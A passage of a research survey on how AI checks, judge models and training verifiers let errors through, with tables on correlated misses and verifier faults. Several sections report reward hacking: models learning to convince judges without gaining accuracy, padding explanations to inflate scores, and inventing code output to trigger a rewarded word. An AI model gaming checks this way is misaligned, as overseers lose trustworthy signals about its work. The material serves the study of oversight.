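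Overlap also counts misses and false alarms together. In the coding cases, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while Gemini and Claude were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict model's false alarms can't coincide with a lenient model's misses, because they occur on different cases. Such a pair therefore has a low overlap even if the lenient model misses every fault that the strict one misses, and others too. Adding the strict model to a stack would still reduce residual failures, but it would also add false alarms. Two lenient models are more likely to miss the same faults. How strict each model was also depended on the task. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was among the lenient models, and Claude was strict about facts and formatting.

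### The differences that seem to help

Checks still made substantially correlated errors when one came from a different developer, read internal activity or used a classifier's output format. In each case, the verdict still came from a large model's learned sense of what looks right. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the clearest contrast. On labelled agent actions, the errors of a rule-based check and a judge model were almost independent (median φ 0.014), while those of two judge models were correlated (median φ 0.43). Differences in how checks reach their verdicts therefore seem to help most, for example when one applies fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. Using reviewers with different strengths, such as one better with code and another better with documents, may also help, but the evidence for that is thinner.

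To see how much each kind of difference helps, suppose two judges each miss 20% of faulty traces, and their misses have a correlation of φ = 0.4.

| Second check | Its miss rate | φ with the first judge | Faulty traces both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar judge | 20% | 0.4 | 10.4% |
| A judge from another family | 20% | 0.3 | 8.8% |
| A better judge | 10% | 0.4 | 6.8% |
| An independent check, much less accurate | 40% | 0 | 8.0% |
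| An independent check, equally accurate | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |

Switching the second judge to another model family reduces residual failures less than halving its miss rate does, if the switch lowers φ by about as much as Gorbett and colleagues measured. An independent check can miss twice as many faults as a judge from another family and still leave slightly fewer residual failures. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the row for the better judge somewhat understates residual failures, because more accurate models tend to make more similar errors.

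An independent check helps only with faults it can detect. An answer matcher can't detect false steps behind a right answer, so for those faults the joint miss rate of a matcher and a judge is the judge's miss rate.

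## Which reasoning errors get through

Checks are best at catching errors that are visible in the text, such as a contradiction or a wrong sum. Many of the errors that get through leave nothing visibly wrong. A step may be missing, a claim may lack support, the argument may answer a different question, the checker may rely on the same faulty source as the model that did the work, or a correct calculation may measure the wrong thing. These groups overlap. Work can also get through, or get stuck, because the checking system itself broke down.

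### Something left out

An international vocabulary of software engineering defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element". In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) deleted those last four words and asked models whether the definition was correct. GPT-5.2 accepted it. Its explanation mentioned a failure of the primary element, so it had supplied the missing detail from its own knowledge without flagging the omission. Naik and colleagues saw judges do the same with incomplete proofs.

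Ejaz and colleagues falsified 4,618 definitions, 2,678 by deleting a phrase and 1,940 by replacing words, and showed them to five models in six set-ups. All six set-ups accepted the same 69 falsified definitions, 62 of which had a phrase deleted. If the set-ups had erred independently at their individual miss rates, the expected number accepted by all six would have been less than one. Leniency doesn't explain most of this overlap, because five of the six set-ups also rejected between 62% and 84% of the correct definitions. But some deletions are so minor that the shortened definition is arguably still right.

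People find omissions hard to spot too. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and models find errors in step-by-step explanations of moral judgements about a picture and a short text. The explanations were either sound or altered by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. Six models that accept images did the same task.

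| Alteration | People who flagged an error | Detection by the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Step left out | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

Participants also flagged 15.5% of the unaltered explanations, so removing a step raised the share who flagged an error by only 24 percentage points. A confident tone lowered that share from 47.0% to 40.5% across all the explanations.

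Repeating the check helped little. In a test with five model calls per explanation, 58% of the omissions went undetected in all five calls, while all five calls caught every contradiction. Changing the prompt helped much more. A generic prompt caught 31% of omissions and a prompt that listed the types of error caught 79%, both with a false alarm rate of 20%. A prompt aimed at omissions caught 90% but flagged half of the sound explanations. A check multiplies the ratio of faulty to sound traces by m/(1 − a), where m is the miss rate and a is the false alarm rate. This factor falls from 0.86 with the generic prompt to 0.26 with the list of types. The prompt aimed at omissions lowers it only to 0.20, a small gain for rejecting half of the sound explanations.

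These results come from moral questions about pictures, where a reader may reasonably think a missing step was too obvious to mention. A missing fact in a medical note is harder to excuse. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight judge designs on the kind of notes that AI systems draft from recorded consultations. Each judge scored a correct note and a copy with one error. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges gave the flawed copy the lower score 79% to 94% of the time. When the error was a missing fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Doctors may not share this weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

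One likely reason is that an omission gives the model no text to examine. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues had already found that language models struggle to identify passages missing from a document, although they are good at finding a surprising passage in a long document. Fox and colleagues therefore had the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones, while another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both versions missed most of the flawed notes, and both failed when the note mentioned the missing fact under another heading.

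Reasoning traces pose an extra difficulty because no transcript lists the steps a trace should contain. The checker has to work them out, as Sun's agent does when it tries to write every step of a proof in full.

### A claim without support

Some errors appear in the trace, but the evidence against them is outside it. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), which classifies the mistakes models make when they look for security flaws in code, gives an example. A model assumes that a function called cache_remove frees an object's memory, because the name or a comment suggests it. If the function only takes the object off a list, every later step about that memory is wrong. The claim looks plausible to a judge who reads only the trace, but checking the source code would show that it has no basis.

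*LogicGraph* (2026) describes similar leaps in formal logic puzzles. A Qwen3 model reached correct answers while skipping the intermediate results that its steps needed. Judge models accepted some steps that formal verification showed to be invalid. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often judges miss such steps.

Claims can also go further than their evidence. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts. One type of error changed the claim that a method "performs comparably to prior methods" to a claim that it beats them all. Two open models acting as reviewers found 12.1% of the planted errors, and 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check claims against results, tables and figures. With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any of the errors that reversed the direction of an effect,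 such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, so current reviewers would probably find more of the errors.

### A correct argument for a different question

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an AI research agent on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The agent included a verifier that checks proofs written in ordinary language, and 212 solutions came through as potentially correct. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians found 12 of them too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed, 50 were valid but answered a question Erdős hadn't intended, and 13 correctly answered the intended one.

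Therefore, 68.5% of the accepted work is faulty if only bad mathematics counts as a fault, and 93.5% if answering the wrong question counts too. Most of the misreadings came from ambiguous terms, because the agent didn't have the database's definitions. For example, "convolution" can mean two different operations, and a proof about one doesn't prove anything about the other. Misreadings often made hard problems trivial, so a disproportionate share of the valid proofs came from misread problems. Ordinary questions with clear wording should produce far fewer misreadings.

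If a proof answers the question as worded but not as intended, a judge that works from the same wording can check every step and find nothing wrong. A proof checker wouldn't help either, because it only compares a proof with its formal statement. Catching the error requires someone who knows what the question was for. The experts spent longer on whether a solution addressed the intended problem, and whether anyone had already published it, than on any other part of the review.

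### A faulty source that everyone uses

Erdős problem 75, which concerns infinite graphs, shows that an error can already be in the problem statement that the agent and its verifier receive. The database had copied the problem accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but his printed statement was flawed. A stronger version in the same paper lacked a condition on the number of points in the graph. The agent solved the problem as printed, and its verifier and the mathematicians who first graded the solution had the same text. Feng and colleagues learned of the flaw only when they consulted outside experts.

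Adding more checks doesn't help if they all rely on the same faulty source. For example, two OpenAI manuscripts borrowed the same construction, which contained a sign error.

Answer keys can be wrong too. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections that researchers use as references. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. A judge that compares an AI's note with such a reference will accept an omission if the reference leaves out the same information.

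*LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract review case in which software converted human reviewers' feedback into labels. If the software didn't find a particular phrase, it labeled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. An AI agent correctly reported that one agreement lacked compulsory tax clauses, but the judge marked the report wrong because it contradicted the label. With the same label, the judge would have accepted a report that overlooked the missing clauses.

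### A right calculation of the wrong quantity

A research paper reported results for 14 data series. The code correctly counted 14 entries, but two were variants of other series. The sentence was about distinct series, so the number should have been 12. The school arithmetic trace that added manatees instead of salivary glands contains the same kind of error.

The example comes from *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), a study of numbers in AI-written papers. In its method, an AI agent must write a recipe for each number, a few lines of Python that calculate it from the raw data. A program runs the recipe and checks that the result rounds to the printed number. The recipe must not contain the printed number or take it from written notes, which may be out of date. An older method, the lookup check, searches the project's files for a stored value that the printed number should match.

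Agents revised papers from ten research projects, adding or changing 1,192 numbers. Nguyen and Bagci drew 300 at random. Two Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, each audited all 300 from the raw data without seeing the recipes. Both marked 13 numbers wrong and 193 right. People then recalculated 122 of the numbers, including the 13 that both models had marked wrong and all those on which the models differed. They found 16 errors. Only 10 were among the 13 that both models had marked wrong, and two of the other six were numbers both had marked right.

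| Check | Agreed errors caught (of 13) | Agreed correct numbers flagged (of 193) | Errors found by people, caught (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 1 | 22 | 3 |
| Recomputing | 12 | 24 | 14 |
| Opus auditor | 11 | 16 | 12 |
| Recomputing or Opus auditor | 13 | 36 | 16 |

The lookup check failed because the agents had mostly calculated new results. Correct new numbers had no stored value to match, and wrong ones often happened to be close to one of the thousands of stored values. The Opus auditor's result in the first column overstates its performance because Opus also helped decide which numbers counted as agreed errors.

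Recomputing missed two errors, both because the recipe correctly calculated a related but different quantity. The Opus auditor caught those two but missed four others, either because it let a rounding slip pass or because it never listed the number. No error escaped both checks, but with so few errors, that would happen more than half the time even if the two checks missed errors independently. People also found no errors among 76 numbers that recomputing and both model audits had passed, which makes a high rate of shared misses unlikely. Together, the two checks wrongly flag 19% of the correct numbers.

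An auditor can lose this advantage by reading the recipe first. In an earlier audit, the auditor could see the recipes and reported 40 errors. A second auditor, who could not see them, disagreed with 17 of those, and in about ten of the 17 the first auditor had followed a recipe for a related but different quantity. In these cases the shared recipe produced false alarms, but it could equally lead an auditor to approve a wrong number.

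### When the checking system breaks down

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that searched for a proof of an open problem about error-correcting codes. Three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewed each claimed proof, and the system accepted a proof only if all three approved. In 10 of the 12 verification events, the Claude reviewer returned an error or an unreadable response, which the system stored as a non-approval. The system could not have accepted even a correct proof in those events, and the stored result looked identical to a unanimous rejection on the merits.

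Gemini approved three claimed solutions that GPT-5.4 rejected, so a system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution three times. No expert judged these three attempts. Ten of the twelve attempts came from runs in which Gemini also wrote the proofs, so at least one of the three was Gemini's own work. The study doesn't establish how much of the benefit came from using a different model as the second reviewer and how much from having a second review at all.

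The agents also shared a library of useful results, which an extraction program collected from proof attempts and reviews. Of the 93 results added, 24 came from reviews that had rejected a proof. One of them reads "gives p = 4/9, not 5/8", which corrected a failed argument but looks like an established fact without that argument. At least one of these 24 results appeared in 11.8% of the library's answers to later agents. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether this misled the agents. The other 69 results also came from unverified attempts. The study covers three runs on one problem, so its counts show that these failures occur but are weak evidence of how common they are.

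Treating a failed call as a rejection at least keeps faulty work out, but Wahi reports a case where a default score let it through. A program rewriting a judge's instructions replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output then had no readable scores, so the surrounding software filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. Because human scores also clustered near the middle, the judge's average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system promoted the broken instructions as an improvement.

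Errors may also get through because a working check never runs. Nguyen and Bagci planted up to six wrong numbers in each of 24 papers and had an agent revise the papers. An average of 3.08 errors per paper remained with no check, and 2.96 remained when the agent could choose to run a check that recomputed the numbers. When the check ran automatically after each edit, no errors remained. The check's recipes for recomputing numbers could expose every planted error, so the experiment did not test whether the check would catch errors in neighbouring quantities that the recipes don't cover.

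A model may also notice an error and still not reject the work. When five numbers in a paper were wrong, more than nine in ten reviews by Claude models quoted at least one of them, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. In the study of definitions, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 37% of the falsified ones. In 62% of a sample of those misses, it had identified the problem but still judged the definition acceptable.

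Wahi catalogues eleven ways in which evaluation failed and concludes that three have no mechanical remedy. One is misjudging which problems are more severe. In one contract, an agent flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, and the judge failed the agent for not flagging a stray semicolon. Another is rejecting correct reasoning because its wording differs from the reference. In that case, the agent and the human reviewer agreed that a clause was invalid but explained why in different ways. A fixed rule can't settle either question, because both depend on what the text means.

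A third problem is leniency. One judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library with passwords written into it, and praised the code that silently discarded every error for being "defensive". The only remedy Wahi offers is to cap the score once a judge has confirmed a serious defect, which is a partial fix and untested. Wahi's catalogue comes from one company's experience with one family of models, so other systems may fail in ways it doesn't list.

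### Matching errors to checks

The table lists the most promising check for each kind of error. Only two rows include a detection rate measured on that kind of error, and one of those rates is based on only two cases.

| Error | Check most likely to catch it | Evidence | Measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something left out | List what the work should contain, then look for each item | Tests on clinical notes by Fox and colleagues | 24.6% to 36.9% of flawed notes |
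| Unsupported step in logic or mathematics | Formal verification | Selected cases in *LogicGraph* | None |
| Unsupported claim about code | Comparison with the source code | Proposed in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* | None |
| Claim stronger than its evidence | A judge told to cross-check claims against results | Alharbi found an improvement across all planted errors | None for this type alone |
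| Correct argument for a different question | An expert who knows what the question was for | Experts identified 50 cases for Feng and colleagues | None |
| Faulty shared source | A check that uses a different source | One Erdős problem | None |
| Right calculation of the wrong quantity | Recalculation by an auditor who hasn't seen the recipe | Audit by Nguyen and Bagci | 2 of the 2 errors that recomputing missed |
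| Failed call recorded as a verdict | Separate records for failures and rejections | None; Xu and colleagues propose it | None |
| Trivial fault ranked above a serious one | No mechanical check, according to Wahi | None | None |

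## What selection and training do to the errors that remain

The miss rates reported so far come from tests on fixed sets of traces. In use, a check also influences which traces reach it. When it rejects an answer, the model may try again, and in training, the model changes to produce more of what the check accepts. Both processes can make residual failures more common even if the check stays the same.

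### Trying again until the check accepts

Suppose half of all problems are easy for a model and half are hard. The model gets 90% of its attempts right on easy problems and 1% on hard ones. A check accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. If the model attempts each of 100 problems once, the expected results are as follows.

| | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
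| 50 easy problems | 45 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 50 hard problems | 0.5 | 4.95 | 44.55 |

The check accepts 50.95 answers, and 5.45 of them, or 11%, are wrong.

Now suppose the model retries each problem until the check accepts an answer. Each attempt at an easy problem has a 90% chance of being right and a 1% chance of being wrong but accepted, so 1/91, or 1.1%, of accepted answers to easy problems are wrong. For hard problems, the chances are 1% and 9.9%, so 9.9/10.9, or 91%, are wrong. Every problem now ends with an accepted answer, and half the problems are hard, so the overall share of wrong answers is the average of 1.1% and 91%, or 46%.

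Retrying doesn't change the chance that an accepted answer to any single problem is wrong. But with one attempt, 89% of the hard problems get no accepted answer, while with unlimited retries they all eventually get one. A limit of five attempts reduces the share of accepted answers that are wrong only to 28%. In this example, 11% of answers accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 50% on the second and 84% on the third, so the number of attempts is useful evidence of whether an answer is wrong. A better check doesn't remove the problem. With a miss rate of 1%, 1.2% of accepted answers are wrong after single attempts, but 25% are wrong with unlimited retries.

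*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) raised this problem when many researchers were enthusiastic about repeated sampling. As a model makes more attempts, the share of tasks it solves at least once rises predictably, so with a perfect verifier it could keep trying until it succeeded. For coding and reasoning, however, developers often have only tests or judge models, which accept some wrong solutions.

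### How training uses a score

Selection picks from what a model already produces, while reinforcement learning changes what it produces. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several attempts at a problem and a check scores each one. Every attempt then gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.

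Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and the check accepts both of them and one wrong attempt. The three accepted attempts each get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77, so training reinforces the wrong attempt as strongly as the right ones. If all eight attempts receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores.

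An answer matcher rewards any response that reaches the reference answer, even if the reasoning is faulty. *ContextRL* (2026), which trains models that read both images and text, examined about 230,000 responses from one pass through the training questions and found that 8.9% reached the reference answer through mistaken reasoning.

### Training with a known true score

Developers usually can't tell whether a rising score means better work, because they have no exact measure of quality to compare it with. Arunkumar and colleagues built a setting that has one, using the access policies described under "Answer checks, tests and proof checkers". Each case has ten features, such as the tool an AI agent is trying to use and its authentication level. These have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can go through them all.

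The program first finds every minimal sufficient reason for a decision, which is a set of facts that settles the decision whatever the other facts are, but would not if any fact were removed from the set. It then measures an explanation's precision (the share of cited facts that belong to any such set) and recall (how much of one set the explanation covers). The true quality is the harmonic mean of the two, with deductions for being too long and for stating the wrong decision.

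The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 150 steps with eight attempts per step. They used either the exact score or one of seven kinds of degraded score, while the program recorded the true quality of every attempt. They then measured quality on 96 cases from four policies that the model hadn't trained on. Before training, it was 0.731.

As before, selection error is the probability that the worse of two explanations gets the higher score. Average bias is how far the score is above or below true quality on average, and a check with a positive bias is called an optimistic verifier. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two training runs.

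| Score used in training | Selection error | Average bias | Final true quality | Steps without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited facts settle the decision? | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only, without precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome only: is the decision right? | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 137 |
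| Each fact misread with probability 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Each fact misread with probability 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Each fact misread with probability 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Similar facts treated as the same | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| A judge model identifies the cited facts | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 26 |

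These selection errors come from cases like those used in training, so the outcome-only figure differs from the 0.504 given earlier, which came from a separate set of fixed policies.

The sufficiency score led the model to pad its explanations with irrelevant facts. If a few facts settle a decision, adding irrelevant ones doesn't change that, so the score never falls when the model cites more. In the first run, the score ended at 0.940 on the held-out cases while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight facts, five irrelevant, and got a perfect score although its true quality was 0.55. The explanations contained more facts but not more words, so a monitor for unusual length would have missed the change. The recall-only score produced the same kind of padding.

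With the outcome-only score, the model soon stated the right decision in nearly every attempt. All eight attempts then got the same score, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal. The score was 1.000, while true quality fell slightly to 0.714.

Random misreading made the signal less accurate but never left a step without one. If the check misreads each fact 15% of the time, it misreads at least one of the ten facts in 80% of explanations. The scores that treated similar facts as the same, used an outdated policy or relied on a judge model did little or no harm. They sometimes misjudged how good an explanation was, but they seldom misjudged which of two was better, and GRPO depends mainly on that comparison.

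Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the 13 runs with degraded scores in a formula:

loss of quality ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a signal,

where the loss is relative to training on the exact score. The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic scores and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so the same amount of misranking did over twice as much damage when the score was optimistic. Their explanation is that an optimistic score gives the model a bad habit to move towards, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes good attempts. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.207, against a measured loss of 0.204. The researchers fitted the formula to these same runs, so the close match isn't an independent test.

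### What did not replicate

The size of the damage didn't replicate. The researchers rewrote the training program in another framework and tried eight further set-ups, with two models and various settings. The sufficiency score did worse than the exact score in all ten runs, clearly in seven, and again led to padding. But the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. The number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision and the amount of training didn't explain the difference.

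The formula's coefficients also changed, to 0.565 and 0.175. Optimistic scores still did more damage for the same amount of misranking, but the ratio between the two coefficients could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10.5. Random misreading at 15% lowered quality by about 0.2 in the original experiment but by less than 0.02 in the new one. The formula is therefore useful for identifying risky scores, but not for forecasting how much quality a model will lose.

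A stronger starting model was sometimes more vulnerable. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini lost almost nothing under the sufficiency score until it had longer preparatory training. That training raised the quality it reached with the exact score from 0.672 to 0.764, but the model then lost 0.087 under the sufficiency score. In the Qwen model, the loss did not increase steadily with ability, so the researchers suggest that a model needs a minimum level of skill to exploit the score.

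When models were also trained on 14 real public policies, the task was so easy that even the exact score gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps, and no loss was distinguishable from zero. When models trained on the artificial policies explained decisions from five of the real ones, the padding persisted. The padded explanations had the highest average quality score, 0.779, although the differences between models were within the margin of error. Citing nearly every fact lowers the overall score only slightly when many of the facts matter, so the padding was visible in the separate figures for precision and recall but not in the overall score.

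### Learning to convince a judge

Gaps in a fixed formula are easier to find by inspection than gaps in a judge model. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how training can find a judge's gaps. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote several answers to school mathematics questions, judged them without a reference answer, and trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The answer format suppressed written reasoning, which kept accuracy at about 20%. Zhou measured accuracy with an answer key not used in training.

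On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed between 20% and 21%. To rule out the training method as the cause, Zhou repeated the procedure with rewards based on the answer key. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. The model had not simply learned to write more, since the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average after training than before.

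These answers also deceived judges that had taken no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The last row is from the most favourable of three runs, and the average after training was 65%. Training with the approval of all three judges as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. It also raised the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which hadn't supplied any reward, from 56% to 85%. Adding judges therefore made the reward harder to obtain, but the model could still obtain it without becoming more accurate.

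The size of the gap between acceptance and accuracy is limited by how often the model is wrong. If A is accuracy, m the miss rate and a the false alarm rate,

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − A)m − Aa,

which can't exceed 1 − A. When Zhou let the model reason in writing, it answered 84% of a related set of questions correctly, and training opened a gap of only 9 points. The danger is therefore greatest for problems that the model usually gets wrong. The effect also varies between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, the acceptance rate rose sharply in three runs out of five and didn't rise in the other two.

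Zhou's remedy is to have the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. The section "Judge models" had only indirect evidence for this. After the training, a judge told to recompute the solution and reject if uncertain still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to state its own answer first, with the candidate's still in view, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its miss rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here.

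Having the judge solve each problem without seeing the candidate answer also worked when the judge provided the training reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three training runs. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, so training with this judge prevented the deception but didn't help the model solve more problems.

The experiment's setup strongly favoured the remedy because the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the model that wrote the answers had to use a format that limited it to about 20%. A judge does not have this advantage on problems near the limit of its ability.

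In Zhou's selection experiment, which involved no training, asking the judge to write its own solution first helped a larger judge but hurt a smaller one. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. Choosing the judge's favourite of the 16, instead of taking a single program, widened the gap between the judge's approval rate and the test pass rate from 20 to 59 points, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. An 8-billion-parameter judge choosing from the same programs had a gap of 38 points, which fell to 23 when it was told to write its own solution first. The same instruction widened the smaller judge's gap from 59 to 64 points because most of its own solutions were wrong.

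### Errors shared within a training group

GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so it matters whether a check makes the same mistake on all of them. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight attempts by Qwen2.5-1.5B at mathematics problems. The errors of rule-based answer matchers had a correlation of 0.530 within a group. The formula for the effective number of checks, applied here to attempts, gives 8/(1 + 7 × 0.530), or 1.7, so eight attempts carry as much information about the matcher's errors as 1.7 independent ones.

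One likely reason is that attempts at the same problem tend to give the answer in the same form. If a matcher can't recognise a certain way of writing a square root, it may reject every correct answer in the group. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots but close to zero for answers with units. A matcher that wrongly rejects the whole group gives every attempt the same score, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

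Xin didn't separate this effect from differences in how hard the problems are to mark, which would also raise the correlation. Xin also didn't train a model, so the study doesn't show how much the shared errors matter in practice. Replacing one matcher with another flipped the sign of at least one attempt's advantage in at most 0.83% of groups, but all four matchers were rule-based and could share the same mistakes.

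### Are noisy checks good enough?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, argue that training can tolerate a fair amount of verifier error. They trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they reversed all the test results for the whole group of attempts with probability p. With p up to 20%, the model finished within 1 percentage point of one trained on correct results, and at 30% it was 2 points behind. Performance fell substantially at 40%.

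The reason is partly algebraic. Reversing every score in a group turns each advantage A into −A, so the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

If the results of whole groups of attempts are reversed with a probability of 20%, the average signal still points in the right direction, at 60% of its normal strength. Other kinds of random error don't have this property. Reversing the results of individual attempts with a probability of 10% gave a final score of 0.863, compared with 0.883 for reversing whole groups and 0.884 for correct results.

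The evidence is less firm than the paper's title suggests. The paper used only 90 validation problems, and the plausible range for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Xin and Arunkumar and colleagues cite the work for a tolerance of 15%, but Plesner and colleagues say their results don't establish a general threshold. Plesner and colleagues also tried replacing the tests with judge models. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its best score was 0.704, and its score then fell while the scores the judge gave it kept rising.

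Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) studied errors that follow a pattern. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Training with a perfect check raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. They then gave the check specific faults.

| Fault in the check | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects or accepts at random, at moderate rates | Slower progress, similar final level |
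| Rejects right answers in a certain format | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The last two faults are equally simple. One rewards opening with "Certainly", after which a model can still do correct arithmetic. The other rewards including "python", which the models did by writing code and then inventing its output. Egashira and colleagues tested many three-word phrases in the same way. Training tended to collapse when attempts containing the phrase were already common and worse than average, but accuracy usually levelled off if those attempts were better than average.

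A check's initial miss rate was a poor predictor of training results. One comparison tested a check that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one on either side, and a version that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided check accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but gave worse results, probably because it pushed the models to err consistently in one direction. The miss rate of both checks rose to nearly 100% during training.

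False alarms were much less harmful, even when the check rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo, the other model, learned to insert repeated English words that caused language-detection errors. Both could then improve at arithmetic.

Mitsuhashi and others (2026) seem to disagree, because random false alarms did more damage than random misses in their school mathematics experiment, cited earlier from Arunkumar and colleagues. *TinyV* (2025) also reports that reducing false alarms improves training. But these findings are about how much a model learns, and a developer concerned with residual failures also needs to know what happens to the wrong answers that the check accepts. A model can learn to trigger misses that depend on a phrase or a style, unlike purely random ones.

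The dispute is therefore mostly about different kinds of error. Random errors that change from one encounter to the next largely average out if the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to less than 1, a condition Egashira and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work. Even then, the training set-up matters. In an early run by Arunkumar and colleagues, 15% noise reduced quality to 0.083 because nothing limited the size of each update. The misses described in earlier sections, however, such as accepting a skipped step or a confident false claim, are patterns a model can learn. For these, the experiments by Egashira and colleagues are the better guide, although they used planted faults and a single arithmetic task.

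When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect check in every tenth training step, accuracy mostly recovered in the cases where it had levelled off. Preventing a collapse required a perfect check in every second step. In most cases, the models kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty check then accepted everything, so it could not find the errors that remained.

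### Filtering with process scores

Training only on scores from process reward models can fail badly, even though these models score each step and so might avoid rewarding right answers with bad reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) obtained scores above 0.9 this way with accuracy below 4%.

Rewarding steps that match a reference solution can produce more right answers but less valid reasoning. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model on school mathematics. Rewarding the share of steps that matched the reference calculations gave 63.7% right answers, compared with 53.8% for rewarding the answer alone. But on a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the step-rewarded model's traces were logically valid, compared with 40% of the answer-rewarded model's. The step-rewarded traces were long and sometimes contradicted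 themselves, because a correct calculation earned credit even if it didn't fit the argument. Giving 90% of the weight to steps and 10% to the answer produced 60% valid traces and 61.1% right answers. The validity figures are rough because the sample was small.

*Beyond Correctness* uses a PRM's scores to choose training examples instead of adding them to the reward, which still depends only on the final answer. The method, called PROF, has the model write more attempts than training needs and separates them by whether the answer is right. Among the correct attempts, it keeps those with the highest average step scores. One version also prefers incorrect attempts with low step scores, and the other picks incorrect attempts at random.

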